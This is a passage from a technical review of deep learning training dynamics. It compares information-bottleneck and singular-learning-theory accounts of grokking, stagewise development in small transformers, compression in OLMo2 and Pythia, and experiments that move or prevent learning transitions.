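The original information bottleneck explanation, by Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby, attributed compression to the noise in SGD, whereas the time-scale theorem uses gradient descent without noise. Robert de Mello Koch and Animik Ghosh had also linked the compression phase to grokking earlier in 2025, in *A two-phase perspective on deep learning dynamics*, though Sakamoto and Sato think that work lacks a rigorous analysis of the dynamics.

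### Generalisation without collapse

Han, Adilova and colleagues (2025), in *Flatness is Necessary, Neural Collapse is Not*, reached a seemingly opposite conclusion. They trained a two-layer transformer on modular arithmetic for a million steps and tracked a clustering score and relative flatness in its last hidden layer. The clustering score divides the spread within classes by the squared distance between class averages. Relative flatness is a Hessian-based measure that does not change when one layer's weights grow and another's shrink to compensate. The clustering score began to fall while the network was still memorising. The flatness measure stayed high, indicating a sharp solution, until about the time the network generalised, and then dropped.

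Sakamoto and Sato reply that the clustering score mixes two changes, contraction within classes and separation between them. If the averages of two classes move ten times further apart while the spread within each class stays the same, the score falls by a factor of 100 without any contraction. Since fitting the training data separates the averages, the score should fall early. Their own measure divides the spread by the largest squared length of any representation. This helps when the representations are already large, as they are with large starting weights, but their measure would also fall if the representations moved away from the origin while their spread stayed the same.

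The reply deals with the timing, but Han and colleagues also intervened in training. When they added a penalty that kept the clusters loose in a network trained on CIFAR-10, it generalised as well as before and its flatness did not change. When they penalised flat solutions instead, generalisation came later, even in image classifiers and language models that do not normally grok. They also proved that neural collapse leads to relative flatness under standard assumptions, which would explain why the two often appear together.

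These findings are compatible with Sakamoto and Sato's theorems, in which tight clusters are sufficient for low test error when the class averages are well placed. But the findings count against the stronger view that a network must compress its representations to generalise. The evidence for flatness doesn't apply directly to singular learning theory, because relative flatness measures curvature in one layer, and a solution can be flat without having a low λ.

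### Explanations that use neither theory

Many researchers explain grokking as a move from fixed to learned features. At first, the network barely changes its hidden features and fits the training data by adjusting how it combines them. This is enough to memorise the data but doesn't capture the structure of the task. Later, the features change and the network finds a solution that generalises. Neel Nanda and colleagues identified such a solution for modular addition in a one-layer transformer. The transformer represents numbers by sines and cosines and adds them using trigonometric identities. This account describes what changes in the network, while the two theories are attempts to explain why training ends at the later solution.

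*Statistical Vignettes on the Grokking Phenomenon* (Gning and Dohmatob, 2026) solves a model in which such a delay can occur without weight decay or a change in hidden features. Each example has a label of +1 or −1, one core feature equal to ε times the label, and many nuisance features that are pure noise. The core feature's weight is the product of two parameters, as in the two-layer linear network described at the beginning, and each nuisance feature's weight is a single parameter.

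Take 400 examples and 360 nuisance features. With so many features, random correlations are enough to classify nearly every training example correctly, and the nuisance weights exploit them quickly. They still leave about a tenth of the variation in the labels unexplained. Without weight decay, the contribution of the core feature, θ, then grows approximately as

dθ/dt = 2εqθ(1 − θ),

where q ≈ 0.1 is the unexplained fraction. This is the same S-shaped growth that produced the staircase in the linear network. At ε = 0.01 it happens on a time scale of about 1/(εq) = 1,000, long after most of the nuisance weights have settled. As θ grows, the nuisance weights shrink in proportion to 1 − θ, and test accuracy passes 95% when θ reaches about 0.83.

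Weight decay has a different role here than in Sakamoto and Sato's account. It limits the final value of θ to 1 − α/(εq), where α is again its strength. With the values above, α = 0.0001 gives a limit of 0.9, which is enough for 95% accuracy, but α = 0.001 gives zero, and the network never generalises. Gning and Dohmatob's experiments agreed with these predictions, including when test accuracy reached the target.

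If there are more nuisance features than examples, the network can fit every label exactly without the core feature. The core feature then receives no training signal, and test accuracy stays at 50%. If the two numbers are nearly equal, some nuisance weights converge so slowly that the network can learn the core feature long before its test accuracy improves.

Accuracy can also be misleading in this model. Training accuracy is almost perfect during the plateau, but the squared loss is not zero, and reducing it makes the core feature grow. The generalising solution also depends on one more direction in parameter space than the memorising one, so complexity does not fall. A delay in test accuracy is therefore evidence of a move between equal-loss solutions only if the loss is close to zero. The modular-addition networks of Cullen and colleagues come closer to this condition.

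Gning and Dohmatob suggest that the move from fixed to learned features may reflect a similar separation between fast and slow processes, though they do not show that the two are the same.

Noa Rubin, Inbar Seroussi and Zohar Ringel (2024) offered another explanation, closer to singular learning theory. They described grokking in two-layer networks as a first-order phase transition, in which a system jumps between distinct states, as water does when it boils. According to Cullen and colleagues, this work treats grokking as a property of equilibrium, with sample size, noise and network width as the control parameters. That makes grokking a transition in the strict sense. But all three parameters normally stay fixed during a run, so a further argument is needed to connect the equilibrium to the training curve.

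### Whether the results favour either theory

The best evidence for singular learning theory is that estimated LLC fell across 100 runs while training loss stayed nearly constant. A rising loss–complexity trade-off, like the one in the autoencoder, could not produce this fall. But the Hessian trace fell at the same time, and the formulas do not establish that the generalising solution has the lower λ. Cullen and colleagues also say that they describe which solutions the posterior favours and do not analyse the dynamics of SGD.

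The information bottleneck account makes a clearer prediction about when the transition happens, and changing the weight decay moved the transition in the predicted direction. However, that prediction comes from how weight decay balances the layers and does not require I(X;T|Y). Weight decay also affects the size of the weights and the curvature of the loss, so the experiment cannot single out compression as the cause.

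A direct comparison would measure λ and superfluous information in the same runs, then change one while holding the other steady. In the closest existing experiment, Han and colleagues tracked clustering and flatness together and intervened on each. Their results favour loss geometry over the clustering of representations, but they measured neither λ nor mutual information.

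## Observing transformers through training

Researchers have also measured the central quantities of both theories while language models train. Nobody knows the best solution or the true LLC for such models, so these studies check whether an estimated quantity changes at the same time as what the model can do.

A transformer language model predicts each token of a text from the tokens before it. It computes a vector for every position in the text. In each layer, attention heads copy information from earlier positions to later ones, and a head's weights determine which positions it copies from and what it copies. Most transformers also have layers that process each position separately.

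Some attention heads have functions that are easy to describe. Suppose a text contains the name Dursley, split into the tokens "D", "urs" and "ley". A previous-token head adds to each position some information about the token just before it, so the position of "urs" now also contains the information that "D" came before. When "D" appears again, an induction head in a later layer finds that position and raises the predicted probability of "urs". Together the two heads form an induction circuit, which Catherine Olsson and colleagues studied in 2022. The circuit can continue a sequence from earlier in the text even if that sequence never occurred in the training data. This is one form of in-context learning, in which a model uses the text it has been given to make better predictions without changing its weights.

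### Stages in a small language model

Hoogland and colleagues trained a transformer with two layers of attention heads and about 3 million parameters on part of the Pile, a large collection of text. They estimated the LLC throughout training and divided the run into stages at the points where the estimate levelled off. Then they looked for changes in the model that matched these stages.

| Steps | What changed |
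|---|---|
| 0–900 | The model learned bigrams, meaning which token tends to follow the current one |
| 900–6,500 | It learned common sequences of three and four tokens and began to use information about position |
| 6,500–8,500 | Previous-token heads started to form, and the LLC fell |
| 8,500–17,000 | Induction heads formed, and in-context learning improved |
| After 17,000 | No significant change found |

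The evidence for each row comes from a separate measurement. Around step 900, for example, the model's predictions were closest to those of a table of bigram frequencies, with an average excess loss of only 0.3 nats. Removing positional information had almost no effect before that step but worsened performance afterwards. To detect induction heads, the experimenters used random sequences in which one token occurs twice, so the model could not rely on memorised phrases.

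The changes are not as cleanly separated as they appear in the table. The heads that later made up the induction circuit began to work together before step 6,500, although this was not yet visible in their attention patterns or the model's outputs. The previous-token heads kept strengthening while the induction heads formed.

Hoogland and colleagues placed the boundaries by smoothing the LLC curve and calculating its slope against the logarithm of training time. A boundary is a point where this slope is zero, or where it reaches a minimum below a small threshold, as in a brief pause in a steady rise. The logarithm affects only the second kind of boundary, because a slope of zero is zero on either scale. A rise of 0.001 per step has a logarithmic slope of 1 at step 1,000 and 10 at step 10,000, so the same threshold is stricter later in training. Checkpoint spacing and the amount of smoothing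 also affect the result. With these choices fixed, the first four stages appeared in all five runs with different random seeds. In three of the runs, the last stage split in two.

The procedure uses no information about bigrams or attention heads, so the matches are not built into it. But the experimenters looked for matching changes only after finding the boundaries, and they based their interpretation of the stages on one run. With many behavioural curves to choose from, some will bend near any given boundary. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* similarly notes that LLC evidence in general is mostly retrospective, and that nobody has yet used the LLC to predict a transition before it happened. Hoogland and colleagues say in their title that degeneracy "drives" development, but they did not intervene on degeneracy and leave the causal question to future work.

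Another reason for caution is that, at the sampler setting used here (κ = 100), some of the rises and falls in the curve may reflect changes in curvature.

### A regression model whose LLC falls

The second transformer had about 50,000 parameters and was trained on a synthetic task. Each sequence consisted of pairs (x, y), where y was a linear function of x plus noise. The function changed from one sequence to the next, so the model had to infer it from the earlier pairs to predict the next y.

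Up to step 1,000, the model learned to answer close to zero, the best guess without using the earlier pairs. Between steps 1,000 and 40,000, it learned to use those pairs. The estimated LLC then fell substantially in two stages, between steps 40,000 and 126,000 and between steps 126,000 and 320,000. During this time, the model kept improving on typical sequences but got worse on sequences with unusually large inputs. Hoogland and colleagues found no significant change after step 320,000. The same five stages appeared with all five random seeds.

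They have a partial explanation for the fall. Just before its output, the model rescales each component of its internal vector by a separate weight, and many of these weights shrank to zero. The output then depended on only a handful of components. Parameters that influenced only the other components no longer affected the output, which made the solution more degenerate.

This describes what became simpler but doesn't explain why training went that way. In linear networks, saddle-to-saddle dynamics adds complexity at each step, but here λ fell along with the loss on typical inputs. A growing sample size can cause such a change only if the constant terms in the free energy favour the earlier solution. Hoogland and colleagues call a full theoretical account of these stages an open problem.

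The regression model also helps test whether the LLC estimate simply tracks total curvature. The LLC estimate and the Hessian trace rose together until about step 20,000. The trace then began to fall while the LLC was still rising, and at about step 120,000 it began to rise again while the LLC continued to fall. The LLC estimate therefore does not simply track total curvature, though it may still depend on how the curvature is distributed.

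### The LLC of a single head

An LLC for the whole network cannot show which part is changing. *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient* (Wang, Hoogland and colleagues, 2024) measures individual heads in the same two-layer architecture. Its refined LLC modifies the standard estimate by letting the sampler move only one head's weights, by measuring the loss on a particular kind of text, such as computer code, or by doing both.

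The curves for different heads started out similar and then separated. An algorithm that grouped the curves by shape, without information about what the heads do, recovered the types that the experimenters had identified separately: previous-token heads, current-token heads, induction heads and "multigram" heads. Multigram heads help to predict groups of tokens that often occur together, though not necessarily side by side. In the second layer, heads that had memorised more of these groups ended with higher estimates of λ, and heads that followed a simple rule, such as induction, ended with lower ones. This order would be expected if λ measures how much precision a head's weights need.

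Wang and colleagues also used the refined LLC to predict what a head does, rather than only matching its curves to known events. At the end of training, the two induction heads had nearly equal estimates on ordinary text, but one had a clearly higher estimate on code. Wang and colleagues predicted that this head had specialised in patterns common in code. They then disabled each head in turn to see which predictions suffered most. Those that suffered most without this head tended to involve punctuation and special characters. The refined LLC had therefore helped identify a difference in function, though the result does not show what caused the head to specialise.

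Wang and colleagues also found a reorganisation that began at about the time the LLC of the whole network was falling. They estimated the LLCs of first-layer multigram heads on text generated by a one-layer transformer, which can predict only simple multigrams. These estimates began to drop relative to those on ordinary text. Wang and colleagues inferred that the heads were shifting from simple multigrams to supporting second-layer heads with harder ones, such as nested brackets. Disrupting the signals from the first-layer heads to a bracket-matching head worsened predictions of nested brackets, and this effect appeared when they expected it to. The reorganisation could explain part of the fall in the whole network's LLC, but the timing alone does not establish that.

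Wang and colleagues can't guarantee that the estimates are accurate, but they do expect them to put the heads in the right order.

### LLC curves for larger models

The largest models with published LLC curves appear to be the Pythia models, of up to 6.9 billion parameters, that Urdshals and colleagues used in their compression experiments. In all but the smallest models, which have 14 to 70 million parameters, the estimated LLC rises smoothly with training. The plateaus that separated the stages in the 3-million-parameter model are missing.

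There are several possible reasons. The curves begin at step 2,000, after a Pythia model has read about 4 billion tokens, so the early stages may already be over. They end at step 90,000 of 143,000 because the later checkpoints seemed unstable. Hoogland and colleagues had expected changes in larger models to be more gradual. A large model may learn many things at overlapping times, which would smooth out the total. The estimator is also coarser. With κ = 300 and nb = 30, a direction needs a curvature well above 10 to contribute close to its full ½, and each chain ran for only 100 or 200 steps. Even so, one estimate for the largest model took about 3.5 hours on a high-end GPU.

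The evidence that LLC plateaus mark stages of learning therefore comes from very small transformers. The Pythia curves don't show whether the same is true of large ones.

### Expansion and compression in OLMo2

The information bottleneck evidence comes from much larger models. Conklin and colleagues used soft entropy to follow three OLMo2 models on the information plane during pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. In the 7-billion-parameter model, I(T;Y) rose first. As the loss began to flatten, I(X;T) started to fall slowly while I(T;Y) held steady, and this second phase took up most of the run. The 32-billion-parameter model followed a similar path. The 1-billion-parameter model began the same way, but later it oscillated and drifted away from the bound for optimal compression.

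Conklin and colleagues suggest that a model needs a certain size to compress data of a given complexity. Size alone cannot be the explanation, because they found the reverse order in Pythia: the 1.4-billion-parameter model compressed, while the 6.9-billion-parameter one was still expanding at the end. They attribute this to Pythia's much smaller training set. Dividing the number of training tokens by the number of parameters puts the models in order. (SmolLM2 is another family of small models.)

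| Model | Training tokens per parameter | Later in training |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia 6.9B | 43 | Still expanding |
| Pythia 1.4B | 210 | Compresses |
| OLMo2 7B | 570 | Compresses |
| OLMo2 1B | 4,000 | Does not approach the bound |
| SmolLM2 1.7B | 6,500 | Does not approach the bound |

The pattern fits the idea that a model first needs enough data to finish expanding, then runs out of capacity if it gets far too much. But the five models differ in their data and training methods, and the explanation came after the results. Training models of several sizes on the same text for different lengths of time would test the explanation.

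### Does compression predict performance?

Conklin and colleagues also compared 47 finished models from six families on six benchmarks. The ratio I(T;Y)/I(X;T) had a rank correlation of 0.52 with average score. I(X;T) alone had a correlation of −0.38, and I(T;Y) alone had a correlation of 0.08, which is not statistically significant.

A correlation of 0.52 accounts for about 27% of the variation in the rankings. The mutual information between a model's representations and a label for which of two answers people preferred had a stronger correlation, 0.76. On the benchmark for following instructions, the ratio had no predictive value (0.07). The models also differ in size, data and later training, all of which could affect both compression and scores, so the result is not evidence that compression improves models, though it may be useful for comparing them.

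### What the ratio measures

Conklin and colleagues treat a ratio of 1 as optimal, so their bound is the straight line I(T;Y) = I(X;T) and not the true bottleneck curve. The difference can be large. In the noisy coin example, where Y matches the first flip 90% of the time, a representation that stores exactly that flip has I(X;T) = 1 and I(T;Y) = 0.53, so its ratio is 0.53 even though it stores no unnecessary information.

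The ratio can also rise without any gain in efficiency. All the Gaussian solutions in the earlier table are optimal, but their ratios fall from 0.66 at β = 2 to 0.45 at β = 5 and 0.25 at β = 50. A model that moved along the true curve towards less information would seem to approach the straight line, even though it had only traded some prediction for more compression.

When Conklin and colleagues used labels of three or four tokens instead of one, I(X;T) and I(T;Y) both fell in the second phase. According to the fitting and compression account, a network discards only what it does not need for prediction, so I(T;Y) should not fall. Conklin and colleagues suggest that it falls because the text before a given point and the text after it come from the same distribution, which makes it hard to compress one without the other. This is plausible, but it would mean that language modelling does not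 separate relevant from irrelevant information as cleanly as labelling images does.

Ratios were closer to 1 for longer labels, which Conklin and colleagues interpret as better compression of context, but the sampling problem with rare labels would produce the same trend. If every four-token label occurred only once, the estimates of I(X;T) and I(T;Y) would both subtract the same average entropy of single vectors, so they would be equal and the ratio would be exactly 1 for any model. The comparison of the three OLMo2 sizes is more reliable because it uses the more stable three-token estimates.

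Some of the results suggest that I(X;T) falls partly because models replace information about the current token with information about its context, so "forgetting", the word in the paper's title, may describe only part of what happens. Among the 47 models, those with higher scores used a smaller share of their representations for the current token and a larger share for the few tokens before it.

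### The geometry of representations

Li, Agrawal and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training*, studied some of the same models without estimating mutual information. They took the last layer's vector for the final token of many texts and measured how the variance of these vectors was spread over directions. If pᵢ is the share of the variance along direction i, the effective number of dimensions is exp(−Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ). Four directions with equal shares count as 4 dimensions, while four with shares of 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1 count as about 2.6.

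This number went through three phases. It first collapsed while the learning rate was still increasing, and the models produced repetitive text. It then grew two- to threefold. Finally, it shrank again as variance concentrated in the leading directions, though the OLMo2 7B model may have gone through further rounds of growth and shrinkage. The loss fell almost steadily throughout.

Li and colleagues linked the second and third phases to different abilities in Pythia models. They compared each model's next-token probabilities with those from a method based on counts. The method finds the longest sequence of most recent tokens that also occurs in the training data, then counts which tokens followed it there. About 89% of these sequences were at most five tokens long. Agreement with the counts peaked late in the growth phase, while accuracy on TriviaQA, a set of factual questions, rose mainly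 in the final phase.

In OLMo2 7B, removing the ten leading directions hardly changed accuracy on SciQ, a set of science questions (from 0.970 to 0.966), while keeping only those ten reduced it to 0.155. The directions that gain variance in the last phase are therefore not the ones this task depends on, which complicates the idea that concentrating the variance helps.

The growth and later shrinkage resemble the two phases that Conklin and colleagues reported, but the details differ. Li and colleagues found their three phases in both model families and at different sizes, including models below 1 billion parameters. Measured by soft entropy, however, OLMo2 1B never compresses in a sustained way, and Pythia 6.9B is still expanding at the end of training. Differences between the measures could explain this, since soft entropy ignores the length of the vectors and averages over all layers. Effective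 dimension also doesn't measure information. Stretching a representation along one direction lowers its effective dimension, but the stretch can be reversed, so no information is lost.

Li and colleagues also reproduced the phases in simple models that they could analyse mathematically. These models combined the ordinary prediction loss, tokens of very unequal frequency, and representations with far fewer dimensions than there are tokens. As in the linear network described at the start, the training dynamics were enough to produce the phases without a separate tendency to discard information.

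Other measures divide training differently. *A phase diagram for training and inference in language models* (2026) followed Pythia 1.4B over 19 checkpoints, and one summary of its activations dropped sharply, recovered, and fell again late in training, much like the effective dimension. *The Stability of Singular Distribution* (2026) found two phases in the weights of GPT-2 Small. The singular values of the weight matrices settled well before the weights themselves. The loss fell quickly until the singular values settled and slowly afterwards.

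*Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training* (Ge et al., 2025) studies when individual features, the particular patterns that a model represents, appear during training. Conklin and colleagues cite such work as consistent with expansion followed by compression. But features could appear on that schedule for many reasons, so this agreement adds little support for the bottleneck as the cause.

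### Whether the two theories find the same stages

The bottleneck account divides training into two long phases, and the second can take up most of pretraining. LLC measurements divided the training of each small transformer into five stages, some of them brief. Both theories are meant to explain sudden changes such as the formation of induction heads, but the two-phase account does not treat that change as a separate phase.

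The order of learning is similar in both sets of studies. The small language model learned bigrams and common short sequences before it could use the wider context. In Pythia, agreement with counts of short sequences peaked before most of the improvement in accuracy on factual questions. This similarity in behaviour does not show that I(X;T) changes direction where the LLC levels off.

Pythia allows a more direct comparison, because Urdshals et al. and Conklin et al. measured checkpoints from the same public training runs. The LLC estimate rose smoothly for both the 1.4-billion and the 6.9-billion-parameter models. Measured by soft entropy, however, the smaller model expanded and then compressed, while the larger one kept expanding. If the smaller model began to compress before step 90,000, where the LLC curves end, then the two kinds of compression moved in opposite directions, with its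 activations losing information about recent tokens while its weights became harder to compress.

Neither group compared its curves with the other's, and they used different text and checkpoints. The 3-million-parameter language model would be better for measuring both quantities on one run. Its stage boundaries are already known, and its vocabulary of 5,000 tokens is small enough to compute the true bottleneck curve instead of relying on the straight line. If I(X;T) or I(T;Y) changed direction near steps 900, 6,500, 8,500 or 17,000 in several runs, the two theories would at least be describing the same events.

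## Experiments that try to move or prevent a transition

When two curves turn at the same training step, neither change has to cause the other. Everything researchers measure in a network depends on its weights, so many curves bend when it learns something new. Experimenters get stronger evidence by changing one part of training, leaving the rest alone, and checking whether the transition moves. The result supports a theory most when the theory predicted the direction of the move beforehand and a simpler explanation would have predicted something else.

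Experimenters cannot set I(X;T) or λ to a chosen value, so they change the loss, the inputs or the weight given to particular examples. Each of these changes affects a network in several ways at once.

### Suppressing grammatical attention in BERT

Observational studies can also miss a cause. In *Sudden Drops in the Loss* (2023), Chen, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues compared 25 copies of BERT trained from different random seeds. How closely a copy's attention followed grammar did not correlate significantly with either its loss or its grammatical ability. But when the researchers controlled grammatical attention during training, they found that it did matter.

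Their measure uses pairs of words in which one modifies the other, such as "old" and "house". For each type of pair, it finds the attention head that best links such words and counts how often that head's strongest link is correct. In ordinary training, this score jumped during a steep fall in the loss that lasted 20,000 to 30,000 steps. Later in the same fall, BERT began to improve on BLiMP, a test of whether a model prefers the grammatical sentence in each of 67,000 pairs.

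The intervention adds to the loss a term proportional to the strongest attention between grammatically linked words. A positive coefficient suppresses such attention, and a negative one promotes it. The table gives averages over three seeds.

| Grammatical attention | Loss, 100,000 steps | BLiMP, 100,000 steps | Loss, 300,000 steps | BLiMP, 300,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left alone | 1.77 | 74% | 1.55 | 75% |
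| Promoted throughout | 2.39 | 74% | 2.17 | 77% |
| Suppressed throughout | 2.02 | 67% | 1.76 | 62% |
| Suppressed for 3,000 steps | 1.75 | 75% | 1.55 | 76% |

Constant suppression removed the jump in grammatical attention and the later jump in BLiMP scores. The loss began to fall sharply at about step 6,000, earlier than normal, and then declined more gradually. Angelica Chen and colleagues think the network found an alternative strategy that relies on more distant words.

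This supports a limited causal role for grammatical attention. The network trained with that attention suppressed still did better than the 50% expected from guessing, and promoting the attention did not clearly improve BLiMP scores. Penalising a network for attending to a word's grammatical neighbours also deprives it of useful information, so some harm would be expected under any theory.

Temporary suppression avoids that problem because the experimenters remove the penalty before measuring final performance. Suppression for 3,000 steps gave a small advantage that had disappeared by step 300,000. Lifting the penalty while the alternative strategy was forming gave the worst results, and after longer suppression the jump in grammatical attention never occurred. A network that has already reduced its error in one way has less gradient left for learning another, which may explain this without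 either theory.

Measures of complexity connect these experiments to the information bottleneck. One measure estimates how many dimensions BERT's representations occupy by comparing each point's distances to its two nearest neighbours. The second neighbour is typically twice as far away as the nearest if the points lie on a line, but only about 7% farther in ten dimensions. The estimated dimension fell for most of training but rose between the jump in grammatical attention and the jump in BLiMP scores. Another measure, based on the size of the gradients, also rose sharply and then declined slowly.

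Angelica Chen and colleagues interpret the rise as memorisation and the later fall as compression, which agrees with the information bottleneck account. But that account places fitting at the start of training, and here a long decline came before the rise. The number of dimensions also does not measure mutual information. More importantly, they tracked these measures only in the unmodified network, so the experiment cannot show whether preventing the transition also prevents the rise in complexity. The theory guided what they measured and how they interpreted it, but it did not predict what suppression would do.

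### Blurring images early in training

In animals, poor vision during a critical period early in life can cause lasting damage. Achille, Rovere and Soatto (2017), in *Critical Learning Periods in Deep Networks*, looked for a similar effect in an image classifier. They first trained it on CIFAR-10 images that had been shrunk from 32 × 32 pixels to 8 × 8 and enlarged again, which removed the fine detail. After a set number of epochs, they switched to the original images and trained for 160 more epochs.

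If the training images were blurred for longer than the first 40 to 60 epochs, the network never fully recovered, and its final error was up to three times as high as without the blur. A 40-epoch blur did the most damage when it began around epoch 30, during rapid learning, and little or none when it began much later.

Networks recovered quickly, however, after training on upside-down images or with swapped class labels. Replacing the images with random noise also did less damage than blurring them. Achille and colleagues suggest that a network trained on blurred images learns that fine detail does not exist, while one trained on noise learns nothing about images.

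The learning rate fell by 3% per epoch, so after 100 epochs of blur the network began learning from clear images at less than 5% of the original rate. This decrease does not fully explain the damage, because a critical period also appeared with a fixed learning rate, though it lasted longer.

### Information in the weights during the critical period

Achille and colleagues linked the damage to the Fisher information in the weights, which measures how much a network's predicted probabilities change when its weights change slightly. In a network trained on clear images, the total Fisher information rose quickly early in training, then fell while accuracy kept improving slowly. Sensitivity to blur rose and fell at about the same times.

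The blur also changed which layers held the Fisher information. With clear images, most of it was in the middle layers. When the blur lasted for 100 epochs, more was in the upper layers, and this hardly changed after the images became clear again. If the blur ended sooner, the network could partly reorganise. Total Fisher information remained higher in the damaged network.

This pattern is informative, but the experiment manipulated the images, not the Fisher information. Fisher information can also fall without a network forgetting anything. For example, in a two-class classifier with one weight and an input of 1, the Fisher information is p(1 − p), where p is the predicted probability of one class. It falls from 0.25 at p = 0.5 to about 0.01 at p = 0.99 because the classifier has become more confident.

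The results also give little support to Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby's proposed mechanism. Achille and colleagues found no clear trend in the size or variation of the ordinary training gradients, and neither followed the sensitivity to blur. Their theory links information in the weights to information in the activations, but only through a bound. It provided a useful measure and a plausible interpretation, but it did not predict when the critical period would end.

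Competition between parts of a network offers a simpler explanation. In *Critical Learning Periods for Multisensory Integration in Deep Networks* (2022), temporarily blurring the input to one of two equally informative pathways early in training caused lasting damage, especially in deeper networks. *Critical Learning Periods Emerge Even in Deep Linear Networks* (2023) finds the same kind of early sensitivity in networks without nonlinear functions and attributes it to depth and the structure of the data.

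The equation for the linear staircase can illustrate this. Suppose two pathways carry the same signal, with strengths u₁ and u₂ whose sum should be s. Each strength u grows at the rate 2u(s − u₁ − u₂). If the second pathway receives no input until u₁ reaches s, no error remains when its input returns, so u₂ stays close to zero. If its input is instead interrupted after both strengths have reached s/2, u₁ grows to s while u₂ stays at s/2. When the input returns, both shrink by the same factor until u₂ is s/3. An early interruption therefore does more lasting harm than a late one, although the calculation doesn't involve information in the weights.

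### Changing the number of tasks

Changing the data can also determine whether a solution lasts. Carroll, Hoogland and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers*, used the same kind of regression problem as the study of LLC stages. Each sequence contained 16 pairs of x and y linked by a linear function, called a task, which they drew from a fixed list of M tasks. They trained a separate transformer with 2.65 million parameters for each value of M.

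A transformer can solve this in two ways. The general solution is ridge regression, which fits a linear function to the earlier pairs with a penalty on large coefficients, and works for new tasks too. The specialised solution averages the M tasks on the list, weighting each in proportion to exp(−E/0.25), where E is the task's total squared error on the earlier pairs. If one task's error is higher than another's by 1, it gets about 2% as much weight. The specialised solution has the lowest possible loss on the training tasks but does poorly on others.

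| Number of tasks, M | What the transformer learned |
|---|---|
| Fewer than 6 | The specialised solution, directly |
| 16 to 128 | Something close to the general solution, then the specialised one |
| 182 and 256 | Something close to the general solution, then a partial move towards the specialised one |
| 362 or more | The general solution, which it kept |

Carroll and colleagues explain this through the trade-off between loss and λ. With few tasks, the specialised solution should have a lower loss and a lower λ than the general solution. With more tasks, its λ should rise above the general solution's while its advantage in loss shrinks. The posterior would then favour the general solution at small n and the specialised one at large n.

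The crossover can move a long way when the difference in loss changes. If two solutions differ by 50 in λ and by 0.01 in loss, their free energies are equal at about 55,000 examples, ignoring the constant terms. With a loss difference of only 0.001, the crossover comes at about 670,000 examples. If the same reasoning applies to training, it would explain why the general solution lasts longer when there are more tasks.

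Other researchers had already reported both the temporary general solution and the threshold in M, but the theory's predictions about λ could still have failed. The estimated LLC of the specialised solution rose with M and passed that of the general solution at about the point where the temporary solution began to appear, which supports the explanation.

Two results fit the theory less well. The specialised solution's LLC stopped rising once M exceeded 32, which Carroll and colleagues had not expected. They suggest that the trained transformers may only approximate that solution. The theory implies that the specialised solution should eventually replace the general one for any finite M, yet above the threshold the transformers kept the general solution. Carroll and colleagues could not determine whether training was too short, the transformers lacked capacity, or SGD behaves differently from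 the posterior.

They also estimated the LLC only at the end of training. Their value for the general solution comes from runs with very many tasks, and it may not hold for the intermediate runs, which passed through that solution temporarily.

The amount of data per task could explain much of this pattern. Every sequence helps a transformer learn ridge regression, but each task on the list appears in only a fraction 1/M of the sequences, so memorising the list should take longer as M grows. *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* (2025) also explains both effects by a trade-off between loss and complexity, so evidence for this trade-off does not by itself show that λ is the right measure of complexity. The paper cites an analysis of a simplified transformer in which the solution changes with task diversity through a second-order phase transition, which is a transition in the strict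 sense.

### Predicting when an example matters

A training example may help a network at one stage and hinder it at another. *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution* derives this from the posterior. It defines the influence of one example on another as minus the covariance of their losses over weights drawn from the posterior. A negative value means giving the first example more weight lowers the loss on the second.

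If the posterior is divided between two regions, with a fraction p in one, the difference between the regions adds

p(1 − p)ΔᵢΔⱼ

to the covariance, where Δᵢ and Δⱼ are the changes in the two losses from one region to the other. If both losses change by 2, this term is 1 at an even split but only 0.04 when one region holds 99% of the weight. Influence should therefore peak during a transition, and it can change sign if one loss rises while the other falls.

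In one experiment, a two-layer linear network learned the features of eight living things, first separating animals from plants, then mammals from birds, and finally individual species. Early in training, the "dog" example helped the network learn about sparrows, because both are animals. Later, while the network was learning to separate mammals from birds, the same example made learning about sparrows harder.

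They checked these estimates by retraining without particular examples. In one test, they removed "dog" for only 100 epochs at a time. Removing it around epoch 3,000 harmed learning about cats the most, and removing it around epoch 6,000 helped the most. Both times matched turning points in the estimated influence.

The test confirms that timing matters, but it is weaker evidence for the posterior explanation. The paper shows the sampler settings that agreed best with retraining, so some of the agreement comes from that choice. Those settings included κ = 5,000, which keeps the typical random movement of a weight to about 0.014. The derivation requires the sampler to visit two separate regions, which it probably did not do with movements this small. The paper also derives similar curves from the equations for gradient descent in linear networks, without singular learning theory.

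In a Pythia model with 14 million parameters, influence between repeated sequences began to change at about step 128 and peaked at about step 30,000. In a similar model, trained afterward and saved every 100 steps, influence rose sharply as induction heads formed. The usual attention-based score for those heads began to rise slightly earlier, so in this case influence was not an early sign of the change.

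The most direct test used a transformer with 3 million parameters. The experimenters quadrupled the loss on tokens that continued a repeated sequence, for only 500 steps at a time. All runs had the same starting weights and order of data.

| Start of the 500-step window | Effect on induction heads |
|---|---|
| Step 0 or 1,000 | Later or unstable formation |
| Step 2,000 | Little change in timing |
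| Step 4,000 or 5,000 | Much earlier formation |

Extra weight on repetition made the induction heads form as early as step 5,000, instead of around step 7,000. The influence curve from the ordinary run correctly indicated when the extra weight would help, so the theory supplied a useful tool as well as the general prediction that timing matters. However, the experiment used only one random start. One would also expect extra training on repetition to help more later if induction heads depend on other structures that take time to form, although the harm from extra weight in the earliest windows is harder to explain this way.

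### Choosing data to steer a transition

Wang and Murfet (2026), in *Patterning*, try to calculate which data will produce a chosen internal structure. They start from susceptibilities, which measure how the posterior average of some property would respond to a small change in the weight of an example. The property might be how much the loss rises when a particular head's weights vary. If χ is the table of susceptibilities, a small change in the data, dh, changes the properties by

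dμ = χ dh.

Reversing the calculation with the pseudoinverse χ⁺ gives the smallest change in the data that should produce a desired change dμ: dh = χ⁺dμ.

They first applied this to induction heads in the same 3-million-parameter design that Hoogland and colleagues studied. The second strongest pattern in the susceptibility table separated tokens in repeated sequences from most others. They multiplied the loss on the tokens most strongly associated with repetition by 0, 1, 2 or 4 throughout training and trained four models for each setting.

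A weight of 0 almost completely prevented induction heads from forming. Weights of 2 and 4 made them form earlier and more strongly. Normally trained models usually had one induction head and sometimes two, while models trained with a weight of 4 often had three. Changing the weight also affected susceptibilities for some other kinds of token, so the intervention was not perfectly selective.

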